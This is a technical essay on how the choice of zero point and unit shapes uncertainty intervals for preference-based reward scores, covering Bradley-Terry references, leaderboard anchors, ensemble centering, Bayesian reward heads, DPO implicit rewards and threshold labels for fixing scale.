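Suppose the estimates for three responses A, B and C behave as if they had independent errors with variances 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25. The differences A − B, A − C and B − C then have variances of 0.02, 0.26 and 0.26. About 196 votes between A and B, and 8 between C and each of the others, would give nearly these figures if the three responses were about equally good. The standard deviations that a program prints depend on where it puts zero:

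| Zero point | A | B | C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Average of A and B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Each row is correct, but the column headings are misleading, because the targets of the intervals change from row to row.

When A is set to zero, the interval next to B is for B − A, and the interval next to C is for C − A. The 0 next to A is the error in the difference between A and itself, and doesn't mean that anyone has measured A perfectly.

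With C at zero, the targets are A − C and B − C. Both intervals are wide because both contain C's error.

When the three rewards add to zero, A's interval describes A minus the average of all three, which is two thirds of the gap between A and the average of B and C. About five sixths of the variance in this quantity comes from C. C's interval describes two thirds of the gap between C and the average of A and B. The full gap has a standard deviation of 0.50, so the 0.34 in the table makes C look better measured than it is.

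In the last row, the interval next to A is for half the difference A − B, and the interval next to C is for C minus the average of A and B.

Combining two standard deviations from the same row as if the errors were independent gives the wrong standard deviation for the difference. For A − B, this calculation gives 0.72 with C at zero and 0.26 with the average of all three at zero, but the true figure is 0.14. The result can also be too small. For A − C with the average at zero, the calculation gives 0.38, but the true figure is 0.51. The errors in A's and C's scores have a negative covariance in this case, because C's error raises C's score and lowers A's.

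Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is no safer. The 95% intervals for A and B are disjoint only if the estimated gap between them exceeds 0.28 with A at zero, 0.72 with the average of all three at zero, and 2.00 with C at zero. A 95% interval for the difference A − B excludes zero whenever the gap exceeds 0.28, whichever zero is used. The choice of zero can also change which response has the highest lower bound.

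### A survey with an unlucky reference

Wu and colleagues describe a survey from March 2020, in which faculty in Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department asked the department about its favorite online activities during the pandemic. Respondents voted on randomly chosen pairs of activities and could add new ones. Over about a month, 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, so each activity appeared in about 71 comparisons on average.

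BradleyTerry2 uses the first item in the data as the reference unless the user picks another. The first item was "Virtual Meeting", so its score was exactly 0. Respondents had compared it only 8 times, which gave the other 20 activities very wide intervals. With eight votes, the standard error of the reward gap between "Virtual Meeting" and any other activity can't be below about 0.71, however many votes there are on other pairs. An interval of two standard errors therefore extended at least 1.4 to either side of each score, and a gap of 1.4 corresponds to winning 80% of the time. A reader of that chart would conclude that the survey had hardly established any order among the activities.

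Under the sum constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval. The others had fairly narrow intervals, and "Online origami" was the least certain of them. The researchers conclude that a poor reference "artificially" spreads its uncertainty to everything else, and they recommend using the sum constraint in practice.

The wide intervals in the first chart still reflect real uncertainty, because the survey poorly measured the gap between each activity and virtual meetings. Someone deciding whether to replace the department's virtual meetings with another activity would need those intervals. But they mislead readers who are comparing two other activities, because the error they show cancels out of that comparison.

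### What the smallest total variance is good for

The recommendation rests on a theorem that the sum constraint makes the total variance of the scores as small as possible. A short way to prove it is to write r̄ for the average of the n estimates and s for any other weighted average that we might put at zero. Then

Σ Var(r̂_i − s) = Σ Var(r̂_i − r̄) + n Var(r̄ − s),

because the deviations r̂_i − r̄ add to zero and the cross terms cancel. The last term can't be negative and disappears when s = r̄. (The published proof leaves out the factor n, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

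In the example with A, B and C, the total variance is 0.18 under the sum constraint, 0.28 with A at zero and 0.52 with C at zero. Setting a response to zero increases the total by n times that response's variance under the sum constraint, where n is the number of responses. "Virtual Meeting", the software's default reference, had the widest interval in the survey's second chart, so it gives the largest total of the 21 possible references.

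A small total variance makes a chart easier to read, and the advice is good for a chart of 21 activities because only one twenty-first of the error in "Virtual Meeting" is passed to each of the others. With three responses, a third of C's error is passed to A and B, so the sum constraint isolates the uncertain response less well. Setting the average of A and B to zero isolates it better, with standard errors of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.50, although the total variance rises to 0.265. With two responses, the sum constraint gives both the same standard error, half that of the gap, so the chart adds no information beyond the gap and its standard error. Prompts in preference datasets typically have between two and nine responses, far fewer than the number of activities in the survey.

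The theorem also weights every response equally. If some responses matter more, we can give response i a weight p_i, with the weights adding to 1, and choose the zero s that minimizes Σ p_i Var(r̂_i − s). By the same argument, the best zero is the weighted average Σ p_i r̂_i. When p_i is the reference policy's probability of response i, this is the average reward under that policy.

A more serious objection to using the sum constraint as a standard is that a response's score depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so A scores 0.5 under the sum constraint. If the developer adds a terrible response D, with a reward of −2.5, the average falls to −0.25 and A's score rises to 1.25, even though A and the gaps between A, B and C are unchanged. A score above zero means that a response is better than the average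 of the collected responses, which is rarely what a developer wants to know.

The right zero therefore depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to replace an answer that users currently get needs to know how the rewards of other answers differ from the reward of that one. If the current answer's reward is set to zero, the printed intervals are the intervals on those differences. They will be wide if few people have compared the current answer with any other, and the developer should know that before replacing it.

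### Leaderboards with one model at zero

Public leaderboards also need a zero, but they score language models rather than responses. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo compared a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, once in each order. LMSYS fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, converted each score into a win rate against the baseline, and computed 95% intervals by resampling the comparisons 100 times.

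The baseline scores 50.0, with an interval of −0.0/+0.0. LMSYS explains that it has no variance because it is the anchor. Its score is fixed by definition, since any model has even odds against itself. The other models' intervals describe their win rates against the baseline. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8, so GPT-4-Turbo preferred its answers to the baseline's more often than chance would explain. The baseline was also a sensible anchor because it took part in every comparison.

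Checking whether intervals overlap can mislead when neither model is the baseline. LMSYS measures the "separability" of a benchmark by the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap, and reports 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto. Qwen1.5-72B scored 36.1 (33.6 to 38.3) and Mistral Medium 31.9 (29.6 to 34.3). These intervals overlap, so the pair counts as unseparated. But if the two errors are independent, the gap is 4.2 ± 3.5 points, which excludes zero. Both models answered the same prompts, so their errors may well be positively correlated, which would make the uncertainty in the gap even smaller.

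Arena also derives its ranks from separate intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. A shortage of votes probably explains much of that range. Comparing separate intervals may also widen it, but those intervals don't show by how much.

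### Reporting the differences

To let readers check any comparison, a developer can publish the covariance matrix. Readers can then calculate the variance of any difference, whichever constraint the developer used. For nine responses to one prompt, the variances of the 36 differences contain the same information. For 130 language models there are 8,385 differences, which would fit in a file but are too many for a printed table.

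A reward model scores responses that nobody has written yet, so it has no finite list of this kind. If its reward is a weighted sum of features, the developer can instead publish the covariance matrix of the weights. For 4,096 features, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

When readers care about particular comparisons, the developer can publish intervals for those differences directly. But the 21 activities in the survey form 210 pairs, and if each pair had its own 95% interval, 10 or 11 would miss the true difference on average.

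Sargent and colleagues correct for this. They fit the scores under the sum constraint and estimate the full covariance matrix. Using a normal distribution with that covariance, they find the 95th percentile of the largest error among all the differences, measured in standard errors, and use it in place of the usual multiplier of 1.96. In large samples, all the intervals then contain their true differences at once with 95% probability. One model outranks another only if the interval for the difference between their scores lies above zero. The sum constraint is a convenience here, since every step after the fit uses only differences.

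Quasi-variances are a compact alternative for printed tables. The idea is to give each response a number q_i such that

Var(r̂_i − r̂_j) ≈ q_i + q_j

for every pair. Readers can then treat the errors as independent, which the usual standard errors don't allow. With three responses, the fit is exact:

q_A = [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)] / 2,

and likewise for B and C. In the example, q_A is (0.02 + 0.26 − 0.26)/2 = 0.01, and q_C is (0.26 + 0.26 − 0.02)/2 = 0.25. These are the variances the example started from, and they come out the same in every row of its table.

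With more than three responses, the fit is usually approximate. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, chooses the quasi-variances that keep the relative errors small, and tests them on damage rates for five types of cargo ship. With the first type as the reference, the second and fifth types have standard errors of 0.23 and 0.31. Combining these as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.38 for the difference. The correct value is 0.26, which the quasi-variances also give. Across all ten pairs of ship types, the errors in the standard errors stay below 1%. For the periods in which the ships were built, they reach 6.5% for pairs and nearly 10% for more complicated contrasts. Firth and de Menezes (2004), in *Quasi-variances*, give bounds on the error and conditions under which it disappears.

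A table of quasi-variances needs a clear label, because its numbers look like ordinary variances. The square root of q_C is 0.50, and a reader could easily mistake this for the standard error of C's reward. Each prompt also needs its own list, because quasi-variances from different prompts can't be combined.

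## The zero point that training chooses unasked

Training sets a zero point for a neural reward model even without an explicit constraint, through a penalty, a prior or the form of the reward. Different uncertainty methods put the zero in different places, so their intervals for the same response describe different quantities.

### Three parts of an ensemble's spread

Let r_m(x,y) be the score that member m of a reward ensemble gives to response y. Choose a fixed set of responses to the prompt, call the member's average score on that set its level s_m(x), and write d_m(x,y) = r_m(x,y) − s_m(x) for the rest. Shifting all the member's scores for the prompt moves s_m but not d_m, because d_m is a contrast. Across members,

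Var r_m(x,y) = Var s_m(x) + Var d_m(x,y) + 2 Cov(s_m(x), d_m(x,y)).

Here Var s_m is the shift variance and Var d_m the contrast variance. Comparisons bear only on the contrast variance.

In the earlier example, three models scored A at 2.0, 0.1 and −2.1, and B at 1.2, −0.7 and −2.8. If each model's level is its mean score over A and B, the variance of A's score is 4.210. Shift variance contributes 4.106 of this, or more than 97%. The variance of A's score relative to the level adds 0.001, and the covariance term adds 0.103. For B, the covariance term has the opposite sign, so the total is 4.003.

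Because the covariance can be negative, an interval can be narrow even when the members disagree. If every member scored A at exactly zero, A's variance would be zero, however much the members disagreed about A − B.

### What shifts do to combined scores

Developers usually combine the members' scores into one number before optimizing it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues define three rules for this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also try the median and the mean minus the standard deviation in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They point out that the median and the minimum are "meaningless" if the members' shifts differ.

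For example, suppose members 1 and 2 score A higher than B by 1, while member 3 scores B higher than A by 0.5. The table keeps these gaps fixed and changes only the members' levels, which the comparisons do not determine.

| Levels of members 1, 2 and 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | A by 0.5 | A by 1.0 | A by 0.25 | A by 0.5 |
| 0, 0, −5 | A by 0.5 | A by 1.0 | B by 0.5 | B by 0.37 |
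| 5, −5, 0 | A by 0.5 | B by 0.5 | A by 1.0 | A by 0.5 |

When one member's level is far below the others', that member supplies the minimum for every response to the prompt, so the ensemble ranks responses as that member does. The member with the lowest level is member 3, the dissenter, in the second row and member 2 in the third. Large shifts also make the median follow the member with the middle level. Which member has the lowest or middle level is arbitrary and may change from prompt to prompt.

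The members' shifts don't affect the gaps in mean reward between responses to the same prompt, because the average shift depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

The standard-deviation penalty fails less visibly. When the shift variance is much larger than the contrast variance,

SD r_m(x,y) ≈ SD s_m(x) + Cov(s_m(x), d_m(x,y)) / SD s_m(x).

The term SD s_m(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the order of the penalties depends on whether the members with high levels also happen to score a response high relative to those levels. In the second row, those members score A higher than B, so A's penalty is 3.32 and B's is 2.45, although the members disagree equally about the two responses relative to their levels. The penalty barely reflects the disagreement it should measure.

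Subtracting the variance instead keeps the contrast variance in the penalty, but the covariance term grows in proportion to the shifts. B would win by 1.17 in the second row with a coefficient of 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n selection. Their ensemble members shared training data and a pretrained model, and differed only in the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the data. The members' levels may therefore have stayed close together, though the comparison loss did not constrain them to.

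### A penalty that puts zero between the compared responses

Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to each member's training loss,

γ (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and γ is 0.01 in their experiments on preference data. (Their published formula adds this term to an objective that training maximizes, where it should have a minus sign.)

If we write the two rewards as μ + δ/2 and μ − δ/2, with midpoint μ and gap δ, the comparison loss depends only on δ and the penalty is 4γμ². If each response appears in only one pair and has its own adjustable reward, the best fit has μ = 0 for any positive γ, and the votes still determine δ. The preferred response's reward is then half its lead over its opponent. Its interval is therefore an interval for that half-lead, and the standard deviation of its reward across members is half that of the gap.

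The same response would therefore score differently if it were paired with a different response. If A is 1 better than B and 3 better than D, it scores 0.5 in a dataset that pairs it with B and 1.5 in one that pairs it with D. With several pairs per prompt, the penalty is smallest when the average of their midpoints is zero. Zero is then the average score of the collected responses, with each weighted by how often it appears in a comparison.

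When a prompt has several pairs, the penalty also shrinks the reward gaps between responses. Suppose people compare A with B and B with C equally often, and A beats B by 1 in reward, as B does C. The sums r_A + r_B and r_B + r_C can both be zero only if A and C have the same reward, so the penalty pulls A and C together. With unlimited votes and a separate reward for each response, γ = 0.01 shrinks each gap from 1 to 0.91, and γ = 0.1 shrinks it to 0.52. The gaps shrink in the same way in every ensemble member, so the ensemble's spread doesn't reflect this bias. Datasets with one pair per prompt largely avoid it.

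Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty removed large shifts between reward models. They used ensembles of five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained separately, to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 90.0% of the time when the ensemble used the mean, 89.5% with the standard-deviation penalty, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. Single reward models averaged 85.3%. If large shifts had remained, the same model would have supplied the minimum for every summary of a given prompt, and the minimum would have done about as well as a single model.

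*RewardUQ* calls this centering "a crucial practical step often overseen in practice", where "overseen" evidently means "overlooked". Yet for the ensembles of small networks, its search for the best settings could choose a γ of 0, 0.01 or 0.1, and it chose 0 for three of the ten starting models. In those three cases, the other penalty, which holds each network near its own random initial weights, was active. This penalty keeps the members diverse, but it can also preserve any initial differences in level. Perhaps those differences were small there, since large ones would have lowered the ranking score that guided the search.

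*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty in a system that decides which answers to label. Thirty language models answer each prompt, and an ensemble's intervals determine which two answers go to a judge. The researchers explain that without the penalty, the ensemble members' reward levels could drift, and the variance would reflect arbitrary offsets.

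In such a system, the zero also depends on the rule for choosing pairs. One rule pairs a response that is probably among the best with one that is probably among the worst, while another looks for two good responses. Suppose the thirty rewards for a prompt range from 0 to 6. Pairing the best with the worst puts zero at 3, so a response with reward 3 scores 0. Pairing the top two, with rewards of 6 and 5.6, puts zero at 5.8, and the same response should score −2.8. Its interval would then describe how far it falls short of two excellent responses.

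### Centering after training

A developer can instead remove the shifts when the ensemble scores a response. For each prompt, sample K reference responses y_1, …, y_K from the reference policy, let every member score them, and compute

r_m(x,y) − (1/K) Σ r_m(x,y_k).

Centering exactly cancels any constant shift in member m's scores for this prompt. The training penalty acts only on the training pairs, so the level on new prompts depends on how the network generalizes. Centering is done after training, so it also works for ensembles that somebody else has trained, and it doesn't change the differences between a member's scores for different responses. It requires K extra responses per prompt, which every member must score.

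The target is the reward of y minus the average reward of the K reference responses. If the developer wants the average over the whole reference policy, the choice of responses adds sampling error. When the rewards of reference responses have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 12 of them has a standard error of 0.29. The ensemble's spread doesn't include this error if all members score the same 12 responses. The developer should still use the same responses for every member, because otherwise differences between the samples would look like disagreement between the members.

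Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this subtraction on single reward models, not ensemble members, so their results apply to scores rather than intervals. They used twelve references per prompt, six from a small Qwen model and six from a small Llama model. When responses were selected across prompts, the subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of them, and the replacements had lower human ratings. For one Skywork model, the added responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the removed ones. With only the six Qwen references, the average rating of the selected responses fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

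A developer who selects across prompts may therefore want to keep the uncentered average as the score. The spread of the centered scores is still useful for decisions within a prompt, but it shouldn't be used as the error bar on the uncentered average. If a response were reported that way as "1.3 ± 0.1", the score and the error would be measured from different zeros.

Another way to avoid the problem is to train models that take both responses and predict which one people will prefer. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains five such models on separate sets of prompts and measures their disagreement about the comparison, which does not depend on a zero point.

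In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, the ensemble was right on 92.0% of held-out comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement between its models, and on 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Part of this pattern may reflect close calls rather than missing data, because the same difference between two models' predicted reward gaps changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 50%.

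### A Bayesian interval that reports its prior

The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* computes the reward as θᵀz, where z lists the response's features. Its prior makes the weights θ independent, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision, so a small λ means a vague prior. After training, the standard deviation of a response's reward is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

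The sum runs over the comparisons, and the weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the preferred response wins. The weight is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are predicted to be equally likely to win.

Two responses with features z_A = (1,1) and z_B = (1,0) share the first feature and differ by (0,1). After 100 comparisons, each with weight 0.25, H is a diagonal matrix with entries λ and 25 + λ. A's reward therefore has variance 1/λ + 1/(25 + λ), B's has variance 1/λ, and the gap between their rewards has variance 1/(25 + λ).

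| Prior precision and number of comparisons | SD of A | SD of B | SD of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, 100 comparisons | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| λ = 0.01, 100 comparisons | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1, 10,000 comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

In this example, the width of the interval around a single response comes almost entirely from the prior. Making the prior vaguer widens that interval tenfold, while collecting a hundred times as many comparisons hardly changes it. The extra comparisons do narrow the interval for the gap between responses tenfold, and the vaguer prior has little effect on it.

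The target is the reward measured relative to an imaginary response whose features are all zero. For that response, θᵀz is zero for any weights θ, so its reward has no uncertainty under the prior.

A real feature that two answers share on one prompt may differ between answers on another, and comparisons on that second prompt do inform its weight. A developer can check how much the prior contributes by recomputing the intervals with a different λ. If the widths for single responses change a lot and the widths for reward gaps between responses don't, the prior supplies most of the single-response widths. *RewardUQ* searched values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1. Across that range, the width in a direction without data changes by a factor of ten.

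To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves out the weights w, which amounts to setting them to 1. This treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is, because w can't exceed 0.25. In the example with λ = 1, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while A's stays at about 1.00.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend the approach to adapters inside the language model. They approximate the posterior by a bell curve centered on the trained weights, compute a variance for each response, and subtract a multiple of either the variance or its square root from the reward. The same algebra applies, with the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights in place of z.

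They aim to signal more uncertainty for text that is far from the training data, and a prior can do this by keeping the interval wide in directions the data doesn't cover. But an unfamiliar prompt widens the intervals of all its responses, while an unfamiliar kind of answer widens only some of them. A developer choosing between answers needs to separate these two effects. The variance of the reward gap, (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′), does this because anything the two answers share cancels out in z − z′.

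### Where implicit rewards have their zero

A policy trained by Direct Preference Optimization defines a reward of its own, which researchers call implicit:

ρ(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

When π is the optimal policy for a reward r, the formula behind that method gives ρ(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, it is an average under the reference policy. Therefore

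ρ(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y′)/β)],

where y′ is a response drawn from π_ref. Adding c(x) to r adds c(x) to both terms, so ρ doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as choosing, among all rewards that differ only by a shift, the one for which the policy's probabilities add to one.

The subtracted term is a soft average of the reference policy's rewards. It lies between their ordinary average and their maximum, and gets closer to the maximum as β decreases. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, with rewards 1.3 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, the soft average is 1.02, so the implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72. With β = 0.1, it is 1.23, and the implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.93, which are still 1 apart.

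A positive implicit reward means only that training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy. Responses drawn from the reference policy have a negative average implicit reward whenever the trained policy differs from it. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier systems subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, and interpret that reward as a rough, single-sample estimate of the soft average.

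Changing the reference policy also moves the zero. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that β log π(y|x), which uses no reference policy, can represent the same preferences. The subtracted term is then β log Σ exp(r(x,y′)/β), where the sum weights every possible text equally. Probabilities can't exceed one, so this reward is never positive.

Because shifts cancel in ρ, comparisons could in principle determine it, though they can't determine the raw reward. But people have compared almost none of the responses ρ depends on, and the same is true of the ordinary average under the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) shows that multiplying the probabilities of both compared responses by the same number leaves the training loss unchanged. If training makes both responses ten times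 less probable and gives the freed probability to text that nobody compared, both implicit rewards fall by 2.3β. The formula fixes the zero exactly, but where the compared pair's rewards are relative to it depends on how the network generalizes.

### What dropout measures

*RewardUQ* computes its error bar on an implicit reward by applying dropout masks, which are random patterns of switched-off units, to the policy's last stage. Each mask gives a policy whose probabilities add to one, so its implicit reward is measured relative to that policy's own soft average, and any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels without a penalty. *RewardUQ* adds β log Z(x) back in its formula for the reward, but this term wouldn't change the spread if it had the same value for every mask.

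The interval thus describes the reward of y relative to a soft average over the reference policy. This is a meaningful target, but it includes uncertainty about responses other than y. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1. Under one mask their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and under another they are 1, 0 and 3. Only C's reward differs, but the higher soft average under the second mask lowers A's implicit reward from 0.55 to −1.07 and B's from −0.45 to −2.07. C's reward matters when deciding whether to replace the reference policy's usual output with A, but not when choosing between A and B, since A leads by 1 under both masks.

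Uncertainty intervals for individual tokens, the pieces in which a language model writes text, introduce more zero points. The model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a reward for each token given the text before it, and allows a separate shift for each preceding text. A token's implicit reward is then relative to a soft average over the tokens that could have followed the same text. Intervals for the fifth and fiftieth tokens therefore have different zeros, as do intervals for tokens in two answers that have already diverged.

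The dropout method comes from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), which uses it to choose prompts for labeling. Its stated target is the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy, which no shift in the zero point can change. But to get the upper bound, the method raises the response's own probability to its upper limit and lowers the opponents' probabilities to their lower limits, as if the worst errors always went in opposite directions.

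In the example with two masks, if we take each response's range over the masks as its interval, this treatment puts A's chance of beating B anywhere between 35% and 93%. Under either mask alone, the chance is 73%. Computing the win probability separately for each mask and then taking the spread removes the false uncertainty without extra computation, because the soft average cancels within each mask.

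## The unit of the interval and the labels that can fix it

An interval for the reward gap between two responses needs a unit, though not a zero point. When a reward model scores A above B by 1.0 ± 0.4, the unit of both numbers comes from an assumption about how noisily people choose. Some newer reward models estimate the noise instead of assuming it, but comparisons alone can't determine it.

### What a gap of 1 means

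Suppose a person who reads response y to prompt x perceives a utility U = r(x,y) + ε, where ε is random noise, and picks the response with the higher utility. If ε follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.28, then y beats y' with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The 1.28 is an unmeasured convention that makes a reward gap equal to the log odds of a win, so a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning.

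Other conventions give different numbers for the same preference. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normal noise, usually with the standard deviation of the difference between two noise terms set to 1. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits this model to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities for a semester abroad. London comes out 0.42 ahead of Paris, so a student prefers London with probability 66%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same probability corresponds to a gap of 0.68, which is about 1.6 times as large, and the standard error grows by about the same factor.

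The convention is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that responses have a quality q in some common unit, and that choices on prompt x are h(x) times as noisy as the model assumes. Then y beats y' with probability σ((q(x,y) − q(x,y'))/h(x)), and the Bradley-Terry gap is the quality gap divided by h(x). With 100 votes on each of two prompts, the results could look like this (± is one standard error):

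| | Arithmetic question | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Noise h(x) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Win rate of the better response | 88% | 62% |
| Bradley-Terry gap | 2.0 ± 0.31 | 0.5 ± 0.21 |
| Gap in quality | 1.0 ± 0.15 | 1.0 ± 0.41 |

The poem's interval is narrower in Bradley-Terry units but wider in units of quality. Comparisons can't correct this, because the votes would look the same if the poems differed in quality by only 0.5 and people chose with ordinary noise. A developer needs only the third row to predict votes, but equal widths in that row don't mean equal uncertainty about quality.

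Noise can also vary between raters. If hurried raters choose twice as noisily as careful ones, their votes halve every gap, and a topic that mostly hurried raters labeled will appear to have small differences in quality. (Raters who want different things cause a further problem, since their choices may not fit any single reward.)

Even how a developer records votes changes the unit. If three people judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a response that each person prefers with probability 73% wins 82% of the time, and its lead grows from 1.0 to 1.5. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports the same effect in trained networks, where Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares gave smaller gaps than those trained on majority winners.

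### Reward models with a mean and a spread

Some reward models try to learn the noise. For each response they output a mean r and a spread s, and they treat people's utilities for that response as normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation. Then

P(y beats y' | x) = Φ( (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) / √(s(x,y)² + s(x,y')²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A response that divides opinion can now have a large s, while a bland one has a small s.

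Replace r with k·r + b and s with k·s, where k is any positive number. The b cancels in the numerator, and the k cancels between numerator and denominator, so every choice keeps its probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves this for constants k and b that are the same for all prompts. But when people only compare responses to the same prompt, both responses in a comparison share whatever constants apply to that prompt, so the constants can differ between prompts:

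r(x,y) → k(x) r(x,y) + c(x), and s(x,y) → k(x) s(x,y).

The shift c(x) is familiar. The factor k(x) is new, and it affects contrasts too. A wins 76% of the time whether A and B have means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1, or means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. In this model, the comparisons can therefore support intervals for ratios such as the gap divided by the combined spread, but not for r(x,A) − r(x,B). They also can't show that people disagree more about poems than about recipes, because that would require comparing s across prompts.

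The ambiguity is even greater with few responses per prompt. For a single pair, the spreads affect the votes only through the sum of their squares, so spreads of 1 and 1 predict the same votes as 1.41 and 0. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, a cautious developer who picks the response with the highest r − s would choose A in the first case (0 against −1) and B in the second (−0.41 against 0). Three responses give three win probabilities for four unknowns, even after we fix k and c. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in the more general case where utilities for different responses can be correlated, pairwise choices can't recover the means and covariances. Asking people to pick the best of three is enough, given constraints that include making the utilities add to zero.

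*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry noise and adds a spread to each response's reward. The win probability is the average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean r(x,y) − r(x,y') and variance s(x,y)² + s(x,y')². The fixed logistic noise sets the unit, but the win rate for a single pair doesn't determine both the gap in mean reward and the spreads. A gap of 1 with no spread and a gap of 2 with a spread of about 2 on each response both predict a win rate of about 73%.

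They also point out that a spread is hard to interpret without the distances between means. A reward with spread 1 is more uncertain when its neighbors are 1 away than a reward with spread 10 whose neighbors are 10,000 away. They therefore define uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. Multiplying every r and s by the same k leaves this overlap unchanged, but shifting the rewards for individual prompts changes it. If two responses to different prompts both have mean 0 and spread 1, their overlap is 1, and adding 5 to all rewards for one of the prompts reduces it to 0.04. In their tests, the overlap was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat. This makes it useful for flagging unfamiliar text, though some of the rise may come from the reward levels the model happened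 to give those prompts.

Another way to learn a spread is to draw a random reward for each response and apply the ordinary comparison loss to the draws. This fails because the loss curve bends upward, so random variation in the gap between the two rewards raises the average loss, and training shrinks the spread towards zero however much people disagree. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, also conclude that this can't work, but they argue that the gradient for the spread is zero, when it is actually positive. They fit the spread to ratings instead.

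### Two thresholds are enough

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* restores the zero and the unit with two yes-or-no labels for individual responses. Each label records whether the utility of the response reaches a fixed threshold, τ₁ for the first label and a higher τ₂ for the second. Together they amount to rating the response as bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching each threshold. In the model,

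q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Inverting Φ gives two numbers, z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), which satisfy r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Because τ₁ is below τ₂ and s is positive, z₁ is always larger than z₂, so the equations have exactly one solution.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response reaches them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, which gives s = 2/2 = 1 and r = −1 + 1 = 0. If we call these thresholds 0 and 10 instead, the same labels give s = 5 and r = 5. The zero and the unit come entirely from the numbers we assign to the thresholds. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both r and s. With only the threshold at −1 and a probability of 0.84, the response could have r = 0 and s = 1, or r = 9 and s = 10.

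Psychologists use the same method for questionnaires. *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions* shows that setting the lowest cutoff to 0 and the highest to 1 fixes the zero and the unit of the underlying variable when the rating scale has more than two points.

The spread s is easy to confuse with a standard error. If 100 people label the response in the example, the estimates of r and s have standard errors of about 0.12 and 0.10. More labels shrink both errors but leave s at 1. The interval r ± 2s, from −2 to 2, describes where about 95% of people's utilities lie, while r ± 2 × 0.12 describes where their average lies.

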